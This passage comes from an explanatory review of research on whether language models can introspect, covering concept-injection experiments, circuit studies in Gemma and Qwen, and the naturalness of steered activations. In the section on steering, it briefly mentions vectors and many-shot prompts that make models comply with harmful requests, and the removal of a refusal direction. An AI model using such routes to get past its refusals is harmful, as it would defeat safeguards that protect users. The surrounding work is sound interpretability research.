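Lederman and Mahowald gave the models a visible hint by replacing the assistant's prewritten "Ok." with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." Neither model began to claim detections when there was no injection, so an out-of-place word in the text was not enough to produce a "yes". With an injection, the hint improved identification more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in identification was from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its largest gain in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%. Because the hint also affected detection somewhat, the two are not fully independent, but the results show that a model can get the concept's name from a source other than the injected pattern.

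In the next experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the user's message instead of continuing it through Qwen's reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at layer 50 and above, Qwen mentioned the right concept far less often. One would expect this if the model detects the disturbance first and the continuing injection later supplies the word.

The results at lower layers fit this account less well. Stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept between layers 20 and 40, which include the layers where detection was strongest. An injection that had already stopped could not be pushing the word directly into the reply, so information about the concept must have come through the key-value cache. But the cache can preserve the effects of an injection without the model recognising them as effects of one, as Lederman and Mahowald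 point out about a similar experiment that confined the injection to earlier text. A trace of "bread" in the cache could make the word likelier in the same way that a live injection does.

The last experiment, again in Qwen, measured when guesses appeared in the reply. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct guesses appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. Another model graded the replies word by word and usually found that the decision about detection came first, often with the first token, followed by wrong identifications and then correct ones. If the model had read "bread" when it detected the injection, there would be no obvious reason for "bread" to take longer to say than "apple". It seems more likely that the model tends to give a default guess unless the injection has had time to override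 it.

Lederman and Mahowald therefore call detection content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something happened and a different process produces the name. They compare this to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people often make up a plausible explanation of their own behaviour after the fact. There is strong evidence that these models can detect an injection without identifying it, but weaker evidence that correct names *never* come from detecting the concept, mainly because of the results between layers 20 and 40.

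#### A null result on the same Llama model

An independent researcher made another attempt to reproduce Lindsey's results on Llama 3.1 405B. Under Lindsey's four conditions for success, none of the 400 injection trials succeeded, and there were no false alarms in 80 controls. At low strengths, the replies were coherent but did not mention the concept. At high strengths, the model named the concept in the middle of nonsense, such as a long run of the word "caps". No strength in between gave both a coherent reply and the right concept. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from the way Anthropic trains its largest models.

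This conflicts with Lederman and Mahowald's results less than it seems to. The strict criterion requires the model to detect and identify the concept in the same coherent reply, which should be rare if detecting an injection doesn't tell the model which concept was injected. The choice of layers probably matters more. The null result comes from injections at layers 70 to 100 of 126, around the depth that worked best in Claude, but Lederman and Mahowald got their best Llama results at layer 30. At layer 80, the model named the right concept only 0.7% of the time. The null result also rests on just two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and on a copy of the model with lower-precision weights. It shows that Lindsey's method doesn't transfer directly to another very large model, but it doesn't show that Llama can't detect injections.

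### Tampering with activations or with the prompt

Even if models detect a disturbance, they may not recognise it as something happening inside them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way the input alone could not explain. Concept injection meets this condition by design, because the text doesn't show whether an injection has taken place.

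Singh and colleagues' other condition is second-order computation. The report must come from a representation *about* the model's ordinary representations, such as "my normal representation was manipulated". This condition is close to Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation, and accurate reports are not enough to meet it. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. Because injected vectors can be very long, the rule might be highly accurate, but it would not monitor the model's state as such. They compare second-order computation to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain a description of the values in its memory as well as use them.

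Their experiment addresses a weakness in Lindsey's design. Lindsey compared trials with an injection to trials with nothing unusual, so "someone altered my activations" and "something about this is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, which they call the gaslight condition. In these trials they injected nothing but began the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X."

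Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, like Claude, detected a fair number of injected thoughts with few false alarms when the only options were an injected thought or no injected thought. Llama-3.1-70B did considerably better than Claude. But Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also reported injected thoughts in gaslight trials. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance, choosing "activation intervention" too often, while Qwen-3-32B mostly reported no intervention. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's results with two options but also failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported any intervention.

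Singh and colleagues conclude that these reports fit a general sensitivity to irregularity, and that there is no evidence that they track interventions on activations in particular. They don't claim that the models are incapable of introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two kinds of intervention apart. They also distinguish knowing that one is in a state from knowing what caused it. A model could monitor its states well without knowing whether a prompt or a researcher had caused them.

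An instruction to be obsessed with bread may well cause bread patterns in the model's activations. If the model then says that it has an injected thought about bread, it is wrong about the cause but perhaps right that a bread thought is present. The gaslight result therefore weakens the claim that models recognise *injections* more than it weakens the claim that they recognise occurrent states. But it does not support the second claim, because a model could answer a gaslight trial just by reading the instruction.

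Not every irregularity in the text has this effect. Lederman and Mahowald's models gave no false alarms when "Bread." replaced the assistant's "Ok." The gaslight instruction is far more conspicuous, and it tells the model how to behave. The studies also used different models, so it is hard to say what kind of irregularity these models respond to. Evidence about the circuits behind detection could help answer that.

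### Are the large Claude models different?

Shiller's study, published in December 2026 with code from the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, considers how models' trained denials could affect the results. Companies often train models to say that they have no thoughts or feelings because they are AIs. A model that says "no" after an injection may be repeating what it has learned to say about itself, not reporting that it found nothing. Differences in how often models detect injections could then partly reflect how willing they are to talk about having thoughts. Shiller examined how such denials relate to accurate answers and tested how far several explanations that don't involve introspection could account for the results.

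Shiller's conclusion that these messy results generally undermine the case for introspection depends partly on his starting assumption. He assumes that we shouldn't take introspection for granted as a likely result of how companies train current models, so the burden of proof falls on those who claim to have found it. Someone who expected training to produce some introspection would find the same results less troubling. Shiller says that definitive conclusions aren't yet possible.

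Some evidence suggests that the largest Claude models differ from small open ones. Lindsey's control questions revealed no general yes-bias in Opus 4.1, and Lederman and Mahowald found little of it in two very large open models, so the general bias may fade as models grow. But in Qwen, at least, the prompt-specific bias persisted at 235 billion parameters. To find out whether Claude has it, someone at Anthropic would need to ask Claude about other models' injected thoughts, or about feeling its hands, while the vector is being injected.

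Claude's success at naming injected concepts does not settle whether it detects the concept or only a disturbance. An anomaly detector could not guess "origami", but concept leakage could supply the name after any "yes". Sonnet 4.5 also named concepts injected only into the user's message, which is better evidence that the model picks up their content, but that test measured only identification, not detection.

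Claude may also detect an injection without identifying the concept. When Lindsey's question did not mention injection, Opus 4.1 reported something unusual more often with an injection than without one, but it hardly ever recognised the concept. Lederman and Mahowald's account would explain this, but the result could also occur if injection simply made the model more likely to answer "yes".

### What sensing a disturbance would mean for occurrent states

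The most plausible interpretation of the results from the largest open models is that they do detect the injection, but not its content. If so, the "yes" cannot come from the model's standing dispositions alone, because the same weights and prompt lead to "no" without an injection. It depends on a condition that the model is in at that moment or was in shortly before, and to that extent the test does reach something occurrent.

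But a driver who feels the car shudder knows that something is wrong now without knowing that a tyre is flat. Similarly, a model that senses only a disturbance would detect its overall condition, not the thought of bread. If it replied "I detect a thought about bread", it would be combining a report of the disturbance with a word that came from elsewhere, and every part of the reply could be accurate without the model having detected any particular thought.

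A mechanism that detects disturbances might detect nothing in ordinary use. When a user asks for a sandwich recipe, bread patterns become active in the normal way, so there is no disturbance to detect. A model could therefore detect every injection a researcher tried and still be unable to tell when it was thinking about bread.

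## Is the report about the state or only caused by it?

A correct reply to an injection doesn't show how the model arrived at it. In Lindsey's "love" example, the injection causes a true report, but the model recognises nothing about itself until it outputs the word.

Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, distinguish three ways a model injected with the concept of love could correctly report the injection. The model could notice that its own text is odd, claim to detect an injection just to bring up love, or have an internal representation of its own activations and notice that they represent love. The injection would cause the report in all three cases, but only the last would meet Lindsey's standard for introspection.

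According to *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a definition of introspection that requires a causal link is plausible only if it specifies the kind of causal process. Even a reliable link that takes little computation may not be enough. Song and colleagues imagine a model with a shortcut to the value of a single neuron. Intuitively, using the shortcut would not be introspection, plausibly because the state is too low-level.

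### Causal bypassing

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a problem for any experiment that changes a model's state and then asks about it. The experimenter hopes for this chain:

intervention → state → report

The intervention might produce the state and, separately, the report, which is called causal bypassing. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as risk-seeking. Training may have given it both a preference for risk and a stored belief that it has that preference. If the report comes from the stored belief, the model would still describe itself that way after losing the preference. Similarly, a person could read that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and correctly say "I'm doing that now" without having noticed themselves doing it.

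Morris and Plunkett thought concept injection was the only existing test that effectively ruled this out. An "all caps" vector has nothing to do with the idea of being injected, so it is hard to see how it could make the model write "I detect an injected thought" unless the model had registered the vector's effects. This argument supports only the model's claim to have detected something, not its naming of the concept, since a "bread" vector can produce the word "bread" directly.

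One could object that the report in the bread case doesn't bypass the state. If thinking of bread simply *is* having an active bread pattern, then the state does help produce the report. But the model doesn't recognize the state before reporting it, and Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is meant to rule out such cases.

Even a "yes" that comes before the model names the injected concept is doubtful evidence that the model detected the injection. Replying to Morris and Plunkett, Shiller imagines a playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work the word "aardvark" naturally into his play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright has the patient say yes and describe an aardvark. The "yes" comes first, but the playwright wrote it only to make room for the aardvark. An injection might similarly make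 a model more likely to say "yes" because that answer allows it to bring up the concept. Morris and Plunkett accepted the point and added a note to their post.

This objection led to Lindsey's control with a concept of the model's choice, which Opus 4.1 passed. Morris and Plunkett suggested a harder test, in which the experimenter asks the model whether it is thinking about one concept while injecting another. *Introspection or entropy?* used roughly this design, and the open models it tested were no more likely to say yes when the two concepts matched than when they differed. That counts against the aardvark explanation for those models. If a model injected with masquerades said yes because that answer leads to mentioning masquerades, it should say yes less often when asked about oceans.

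*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Lindsey and colleagues, adds a prompt that rewards detection but penalises the model for mentioning any concept. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B still detected a moderate share of injections, with no false alarms. But a prompt that demanded a rigid yes-or-no format suppressed detection in Gemma, though not in Qwen. Thompson and colleagues also found, in pilot tests on an untrained model, that asking for a one-word answer lowered detection. Some of the smaller models' "yes" answers may therefore be only a way to lead into mentioning the injected concept, though probably not all of them are.

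### How an injection becomes a "yes" in Gemma

Behavioural tests can only narrow down the possible routes. Macar and colleagues tried to trace the actual one inside Gemma3-27B.

They first asked whether detection depends on a single direction in activation space. Some concept vectors might happen to point partly towards "yes", in which case detection would be little more than an accident of geometry. Of their 500 concepts, Gemma detected 242 in at least 32% of trials and the other 258 less often. The researchers took the direction *d* that separates the averages of these two groups and split every concept vector *v* into two parts:

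*v* = (*v* · *d*)*d* + *r*

The first part is how far the vector points along *d*, and *r* is everything else. Exchanging either one between the groups had similar effects on detection rates. The rate for well-detected concepts fell from 66% to 39% when they received a first part from the other group, and to 44% when they received the other group's *r*. The rate for poorly detected concepts rose from 9% to about a third in both cases. Detection therefore doesn't depend only on the first part, since exchanging it would then have exchanged the groups' detection rates, and exchanging *r* would have had no effect.

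In another test, the researchers took pairs of concept vectors, A and B, and injected both A − B and B − A. If detection meant passing a threshold along one direction, the model could detect at most one of these, because each is the negative of the other. It detected both in 23% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3% of pairs of poorly detected ones. So a push along a single "yes" direction can't be the whole explanation in Gemma. But a detector of general unusualness would pass both tests.

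#### Gates and evidence carriers

The researchers found that the important steps happen mostly in the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. They studied the MLPs with transcoders, separately trained approximations that break an MLP's work into features. Each feature responds to a certain kind of input, and two groups of features stood out.

*Gate* features push the answer towards "No". They are typically most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger, even if the researchers reverse its direction. In ordinary text, many of them respond just before or during a negative answer to a question. When the researchers reset the top gates to their uninjected levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from an injected run into an uninjected one made Gemma report a detection in up to 25% of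 trials. The 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes" had no such effect. Gemma seems to report an injected thought because its tendency to answer "No" has been suppressed.

*Evidence-carrier* features switch off the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of these carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection, and each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in that feature's preferred direction. Some match the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and abrupt turns in informal writing. No small group of carriers is essential, but resetting all the carriers that feed the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

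This circuit would explain how a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept. Injecting "granite" and injecting "constellations" activate different carriers, but those carriers suppress the same gates, so a suppressed gate carries little information about which concept was injected. Naming the concept mostly uses other pathways. When the researchers prefilled Gemma's claim of detection and had it supply only the name, resetting the gates lowered its success rate from 58% to 46%, a far smaller drop than for detection.

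#### What post-training adds

Gemma's base model claims to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. At the injection strength used for most of the experiments, the finished model makes this claim in a similar share of trials with an injection, but in none without one. The main gate's response to injections is also much weaker in the base model.

To find which training stage matters, the researchers tested successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model released at each stage of training. After training on example answers, the model still reported thoughts more often without an injection than with one. This reversed after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies to the same prompt. In the researchers' own training runs, DPO raised the detection rate to 14 percentage points above the false-alarm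 rate. Training on the better replies alone left it about 14 points below, and DPO with the preferences reversed left it 22 points below. The topic of the replies made little difference.

Post-training therefore seems to make the model reliably answer "no", a response that injections can disturb. Macar and colleagues did not establish why training that compares replies has this effect, but nothing in it looks like training in self-observation. By default, the finished model also reports fewer injections than it can detect.

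### Separating whether from where

The work on Gemma relies on approximations of the model and on another model's judgment of its replies. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used neither in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed three smaller models ten labelled words and either added a concept vector at one of the words or added nothing. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word or "none". The visible text was the same in both cases, and the researchers took the model's answer from the scores for the first token, before it had written anything from which it could infer whether a vector had been added, or where.

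Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models found the right word in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of the other trials. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers had picked the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary round. They also injected in the first few layers, with vectors three to six times as long as the original activation, which must nearly mask the word already there.

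Even at such early layers, injecting a concept does not seem to work like changing a word. When the researchers replaced a word in the text with the concept's name and injected nothing, the models picked it out no more than 11% of the time. When they injected random vectors of the same length, the models reported a position about as often as they did with no injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to what is injected, not merely to the presence of an injection. The comparison is uneven because they selected the concepts for success and did not select the random directions, but it does show that a vector's length alone is not enough to make the models report a position more often.

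They then looked for the attention heads responsible. A head is one of several units in a layer's attention that each decide separately which earlier positions to read from. In each model, they found 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer that affect which position it reports. Gemma-3-12B shows how these work together. The researchers started from a run with no injection and copied in what each group of heads had produced during a run with one:

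| Gate heads from | Router heads from | Gemma reports a position |
|---|---|---|
| run without injection | run without injection | 12% |
| run without injection | run with injection | 10% |
| run with injection | run without injection | 43% |
| run with injection | run with injection | 62% |

The models could use the router heads' information about the position only when the gate heads also signalled a change. When the gate heads' activity came from an injection at one word and the router heads' activity from an injection at another, Gemma's answer matched the router heads' word in 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 5%. Results were similar for the other two models.

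Heads matter a lot here, whereas Macar and colleagues found no single head that mattered in the larger Gemma. The experiments differ in where they inject the pattern. In Lindsey's procedure, which Macar and colleagues follow, the injection continues through the answer, so the pattern is already present where the model uses it. When the pattern is injected only at a single earlier word, attention has to move it to the answer.

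Zou and colleagues argue that their results support a "functional metacognitive interpretation". If the model translated the disturbance directly into a label, supplying the position should have been enough to produce the label. On their account, a separate process regulates whether the model expresses information about the disturbance. They accept that anomaly detection may be the first stage of this process and make no claims about awareness or experience.

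This argument rules out the simplest version of the "love" case, in which a state turns directly into a word. But an extra step between a state and a report need not represent the state. A burglar alarm has the same structure. One part controls whether the alarm sounds, another indicates which window is open, and disabling the first silences the second. The gate heads might only control the choice between "none" and any other answer, since the researchers found them by searching for heads that shift that choice. No one has yet tested whether the same heads contribute to free-form reports or respond to other kinds of internal change.

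### Deciding and reporting with the same parts

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, start from the behaviour that a report describes. They reason that if the same internal computation produces a model's choices and its account of them, this is evidence that the account is grounded, rather than a coincidence or a separately learned belief.

They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character gave five attributes, such as price and noise, weights that the training data never stated. In separate conversations, they then asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000 the correlation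 between reports and choices had risen to 0.83, although they had not trained the model to report anything.

Over the same period, the learned preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough. In a smaller model that had failed to report its preferences accurately, confining training to the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate.

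To measure shared computation, they trained 32 pairs of models to make similar choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many components to recover the same share of the effect.

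The two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't yet certify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose account is true but has some other source. This would be another case of causal bypassing, and the method at least provides a way to look for it.

More basically, the study doesn't test reports of occurrent states. A preference for quiet washing machines is a disposition, and the model chose and reported in separate conversations, so its report couldn't draw on the momentary state behind any particular choice. Even if someone applied the test to momentary states, shared computation is only evidence that a report has the right cause. It doesn't show that the model represents the state as a state. The model that blurts out "love" might pass with a very high score, because the same pattern would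 drive both its talk about love and its report of thinking about it.

### Training a model to notice injections

A model that represented its own thoughts as thoughts should be able to do more with them than report them. Thompson and colleagues tested this by training Gemma3-27B to detect and name injected concepts. They avoided several weaknesses of Lindsey's procedure by using concept vectors at their original length, injecting only during the prompt, and asking about detection and naming separately. Some prompts had the model answer "east" for an injection and "west" for none, so that a bias towards saying "yes" would not affect the answer.

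The model quickly learned to detect injections. On 50 concepts it had not trained on, it detected every injection with no false alarms. A version also trained to name the concepts got 84.6% of them right, and some of its mistakes were close, such as "perspicuity" for "perception". But training on detection alone raised naming accuracy only from 0% to 2.6%.

The researchers then tried tasks that a general model of one's own thoughts might help with. They told Gemma to think about a concept, or not to think about it, while copying out an unrelated sentence, and measured how strongly the concept appeared in its activations. Neither kind of training produced a statistically significant change in this control. They also injected concepts and asked about their properties without letting the model name them. The version trained to name concepts answered "living" for concrete, symbols and spears.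 It replied "Popes" when asked whether the injected concept "popes" was living or nonliving. It placed sheep in "the sweet basil!" and answered "champions" when asked for the opposite of the injected concept "champions".

Thompson and colleagues conclude that detecting and naming injections may have little to do with internal self-modelling. The evidence from the property questions is thin, because they used only six concepts for each question and judged the answers by eye. A model that has just learned to name injected concepts may also answer these questions with the name out of habit, even if it could use the information in other ways. And Lindsey acknowledges that control may not require introspective awareness, which makes it a questionable test of introspection. Still, near-perfect scores on the injection test evidently don't require a flexible representation of one's own thoughts,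 because a model with such scores failed to say that a spear isn't alive.

### Whose state is it?

Lindsey's fourth criterion is weaker than the word "metacognitive" may suggest. The internal representation only has to register that the thought is unusual in its context. Gemma's evidence carriers and gates arguably do this. Together they produce a signal that is distinct from the bread pattern, depends on it and comes before the answer.

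But Gemma's gates respond to negative answers in ordinary text, so a quiet gate may mean only "don't say no here", without referring to thoughts or to Gemma. The reference to both would then come from the prompt, which asks the model about injected thoughts. On this reading, the signal is derived from the model's state but doesn't represent it *as* a state of the model.

The evidence on ownership favours the modest description. When Macar and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that the user had to detect the injections, Gemma still reported them at a lower but significant rate, with no false alarms. Large Qwen and Llama models also sometimes reported that a different model had received the injection. A person in pain doesn't normally have to work out whose pain it is, whereas these models seem to detect an anomaly and use the prompt to identify whom it concerns. Lindsey leaves open how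 far models tie their internal states to the assistant in particular, rather than to the user or anyone else in the text.

None of these circuit studies examined Claude, and a larger model may do more with the same kind of signal. A good test would be to find the signal that leads Claude to answer "yes", alter it, and see whether this also changes its answers to other questions about the same thought, such as how strong it is or when it began, without changing its answers about other speakers.

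## Is an injected vector a state the model could have been in on its own?

Whether an injected pattern is a natural state of the model depends on what "natural" means. It could mean any of four things:

- The altered activation really occurs.
- Something like it would arise without interference.
- Later layers use it as they normally use the concept.
- Its outside cause does not disqualify it.

An injection puts the model in a real momentary state, since every later layer computes from the altered activation. But adding random noise would do that too, so the fact that the state occurs is very weak evidence that the model could have reached it by itself.

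### Could a prompt produce the same activation?

Without the injected vector, the model almost certainly could not have reached exactly the same state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved this for steering, which means adding vectors to activations, in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so one could in principle list every possible prompt, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position. Activation space is continuous, so these activations are separate points with gaps between them, and adding a vector to one of them almost surely leads into a gap. The proof covers vectors that researchers obtain by subtracting one average from another, which is close to how they make concept vectors. Someone could choose a vector specifically to reach another prompt's activation, but the steered run and that prompt's run would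 almost surely diverge at the next token.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small models, using vectors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests or make it behave like an evil character. They tried every token at the first position, kept the one whose activation matched, and moved on to the next position. This search recovered the original prompts from normal activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When they settled for the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back. If concept vectors behave the same way, injecting a vector for bread into a question gives the model an odd version of that question's activation rather than the one it would have if the question were about bread.

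The theorem requires an exact match, though, which is a very strict standard. Adding a random vector a billionth as long as the injected one would also produce an activation that no prompt can reproduce, but nobody would call the result an unnatural state. Human brains probably never repeat a state exactly either. How close an altered activation comes to natural ones matters more, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work.

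A long prompt full of examples can also get a model to answer harmful requests. More worryingly, they found that a small Llama model given 32 to 64 examples began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Two states can therefore lead to the same behaviour without being much alike.

### How large is a normal bread pattern?

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a typical injected vector had a length of about 18,700. The obvious way to judge this length is to divide it by the usual length of an activation at that layer. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which steers models along directions linked to moral reasoning, argues that only this ratio is meaningful, because two models may need very different raw strengths for the same effect. The ratio was about 0.14 in one of the models it steered, whereas Zou and colleagues added vectors three to six times as long as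 the original activation.

A single ratio may not be very informative for the Gemma model that Macar and colleagues used. Singh and colleagues note that activations in Gemma 3 are very long, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that activation length varies much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen.

The way concept vectors are made gives a better way to judge their size. Since a bread vector is the bread activation minus the average activation for other words, adding it to that average at strength 1 gives back the bread activation. At strength 4, the result is four times as far from the average as the model's activation is when a user asks about bread. Lindsey's best strengths, 2 and 4, are both above the natural strength of 1. A model might represent bread more strongly in some other context, so this comparison doesn't prove that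 the size is unnatural, but a factor of four is large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a similar comparison for ordinary steering, rescaling its vector to the size of a difference between two of the model's own activations.

Macar and colleagues also measured how much ordinary prompts vary along the direction that separates well-detected concepts from poorly detected ones. Prompts about concrete objects averaged 2,661 and prompts involving self-correction averaged −3,468, a difference of about 6,100. A typical injected vector is three times as long as that difference, though only part of the vector lies along this direction.

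Gemma detected larger injections more often, about 11% at strength 2 and 38% at strength 4. But detection doesn't require an unnaturally large injection. Removing a direction that makes the model refuse requests raised detection at strength 2 to 64%, with 7% false alarms. After Thompson and colleagues trained Gemma, it detected every injection at strength 1. In the untrained model, detection at a fixed strength had a slightly negative correlation with the length of the concept vector, so a mechanism that responds only to activation length would not explain which concepts Gemma detects.

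An activation can have a normal length and still be unusual. *Rule vs. Consequence* checked each number in its steered activations separately and found that 94.2% lay within three standard deviations of their usual average. If the numbers followed a bell curve, 99.7% would do so without steering. Checking each number separately also can't reveal unusual combinations. For example, a height of 190 centimetres and a weight of 50 kilograms are each fairly ordinary, but it is unusual for one person to have both.

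Steering also moves an activation in a straight line, whereas natural activations may lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a surface to natural activations and steers along it, a safeguard that concept injection lacks. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that output gets worse as steering moves activations further from natural ones, and gets worse faster in some directions than in others. This assumption would fit the garbled replies Lindsey got at high strengths, and might explain why the best strength varies by concept.

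Some interventions stay closer to the model's ordinary activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) changed the confidence Gemma 3 expressed by altering its activations. The altered activations had a similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Activations at the same position differ by about this much between ordinary trials. So researchers can change what a model reports while keeping its activations close to their natural range, though the standard injection test doesn't require this.

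### Timing, layers and context

Injected patterns also differ from natural ones in when and where they appear. In Lindsey's main test, the same vector stays present throughout the question and answer, while a model's active concepts normally change from token to token. However, models don't seem to be detecting this constant presence. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen's reply, detection hardly changed, and in *Latent Introspection* the vector is never active while the model writes. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt. According to Macar and colleagues, the models in that study learned to detect injections of new concepts with up to 95.5% accuracy, though training may have taught them to notice something that untrained models would miss.

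If researchers inject the concept *bread* at layer 37, the earlier layers process the question as usual, with no trace of bread, and then the concept appears at full strength in a single step. Concepts can also first appear in the middle of a model naturally. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues show that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its intermediate layers represent *spider*, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the model gets to *spider* from "spins" and "webs", whereas nothing in the earlier layers leads up to an injected concept.

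The lack of support in the context is probably the most important of these differences, since nothing in a conversation about interpretability research would make a model think of bread. But models can also represent concepts that the context doesn't support without any interference. Sonnet 4.5 represented "elephant" while reading a version of the question about injected thoughts, although the text didn't mention elephants. The question may have prompted this indirectly, much as being told to think of anything makes some things more likely to come to mind than others.

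### When an unusual activation opens an unused pathway

An unusual activation is misleading only if later layers respond to it in a way they otherwise wouldn't. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common kinds of intervention, including one that uses an average difference much as concept injection does. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. Grant and colleagues call such a difference harmless if it doesn't change what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

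They illustrate the pernicious kind with a tiny network whose activations have four numbers. Two inputs of type A give (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two of type B give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and switches on only if the result is above zero. The results for these four inputs are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the unit is off for all of them.

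The average difference between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's result is now 0.5, so it switches on. The network classifies an input as A if any unit is active, so it classifies the altered input as A, as a researcher would hope. But the other units are off, so the classification depends entirely on a unit that plays no part in recognising a real A.

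Injecting a bread vector could likewise make a model say "I detect an injected thought" through a pathway that bread never activates in ordinary conversation. That would undermine the claim that models can report natural thoughts, which requires a pathway that works without an injection, but not the claim that they can detect injections. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from the model's natural states is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

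Their example shows that this can happen, but researchers disagree about how common it is in real models. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tries to make the question testable by giving a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on a set of ordinary prompts. Because the researchers know which interventions are misleading, they can check whether a proposed warning sign identifies them. Distance from natural activations may be one such sign. In an artificial task that Grant and colleagues built, interventions that moved activations further from natural ones worked less well on new cases.

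When Macar and colleagues injected a vector for bread into Gemma, features for food were among those that contributed to detection, so the later layers processed the injected pattern at least partly as the concept of bread. This is some reassurance that the injected state resembles one the model could have been in on its own.

### The J-lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues give the most detailed evidence about how later layers use an artificially placed concept. Their main tool, the J-lens, finds the words that an activation disposes a model to say, now or later.

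It works as follows. A small change to the activation at one layer and token position will shift the final-layer activations at that position and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian describes how each number in the original activation affects each number in the final layer. The researchers compute this matrix at many positions in 1,000 prompts and take the average:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(chosen layer, position *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

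Multiplying an activation by *J* estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's output matrix then turns that estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context, so an activation scores highly for "bread" only if it tends to make the model say "bread" across many contexts.

This gives every token its own direction at each layer, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The number must be limited because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and enough of them might be able to produce any activation. An ordinary activation has a part inside the J-space, which is the best approximation that a few J-lens vectors can give, and a remainder outside it.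 The part inside accounts for at most about 10% of the variance of activations. The method in its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise.

Changing what is in the J-space can change the model's reasoning as well as its choice of words. When the researchers swapped *spider* for *ant* in the question about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. A vector that only made the word "ant" more likely would have produced "ant". Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 similar questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping *France* for *China* gave the right new answer whether the question was about a capital, a language or a continent. In a wider test that also included months, animals and numbers, however, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. The successful swaps are good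 evidence that later layers can use an inserted concept as they use one that arose naturally. A swap is gentler than an ordinary injection, though, because it removes one concept as it adds the other and can keep the overall amount about the same.

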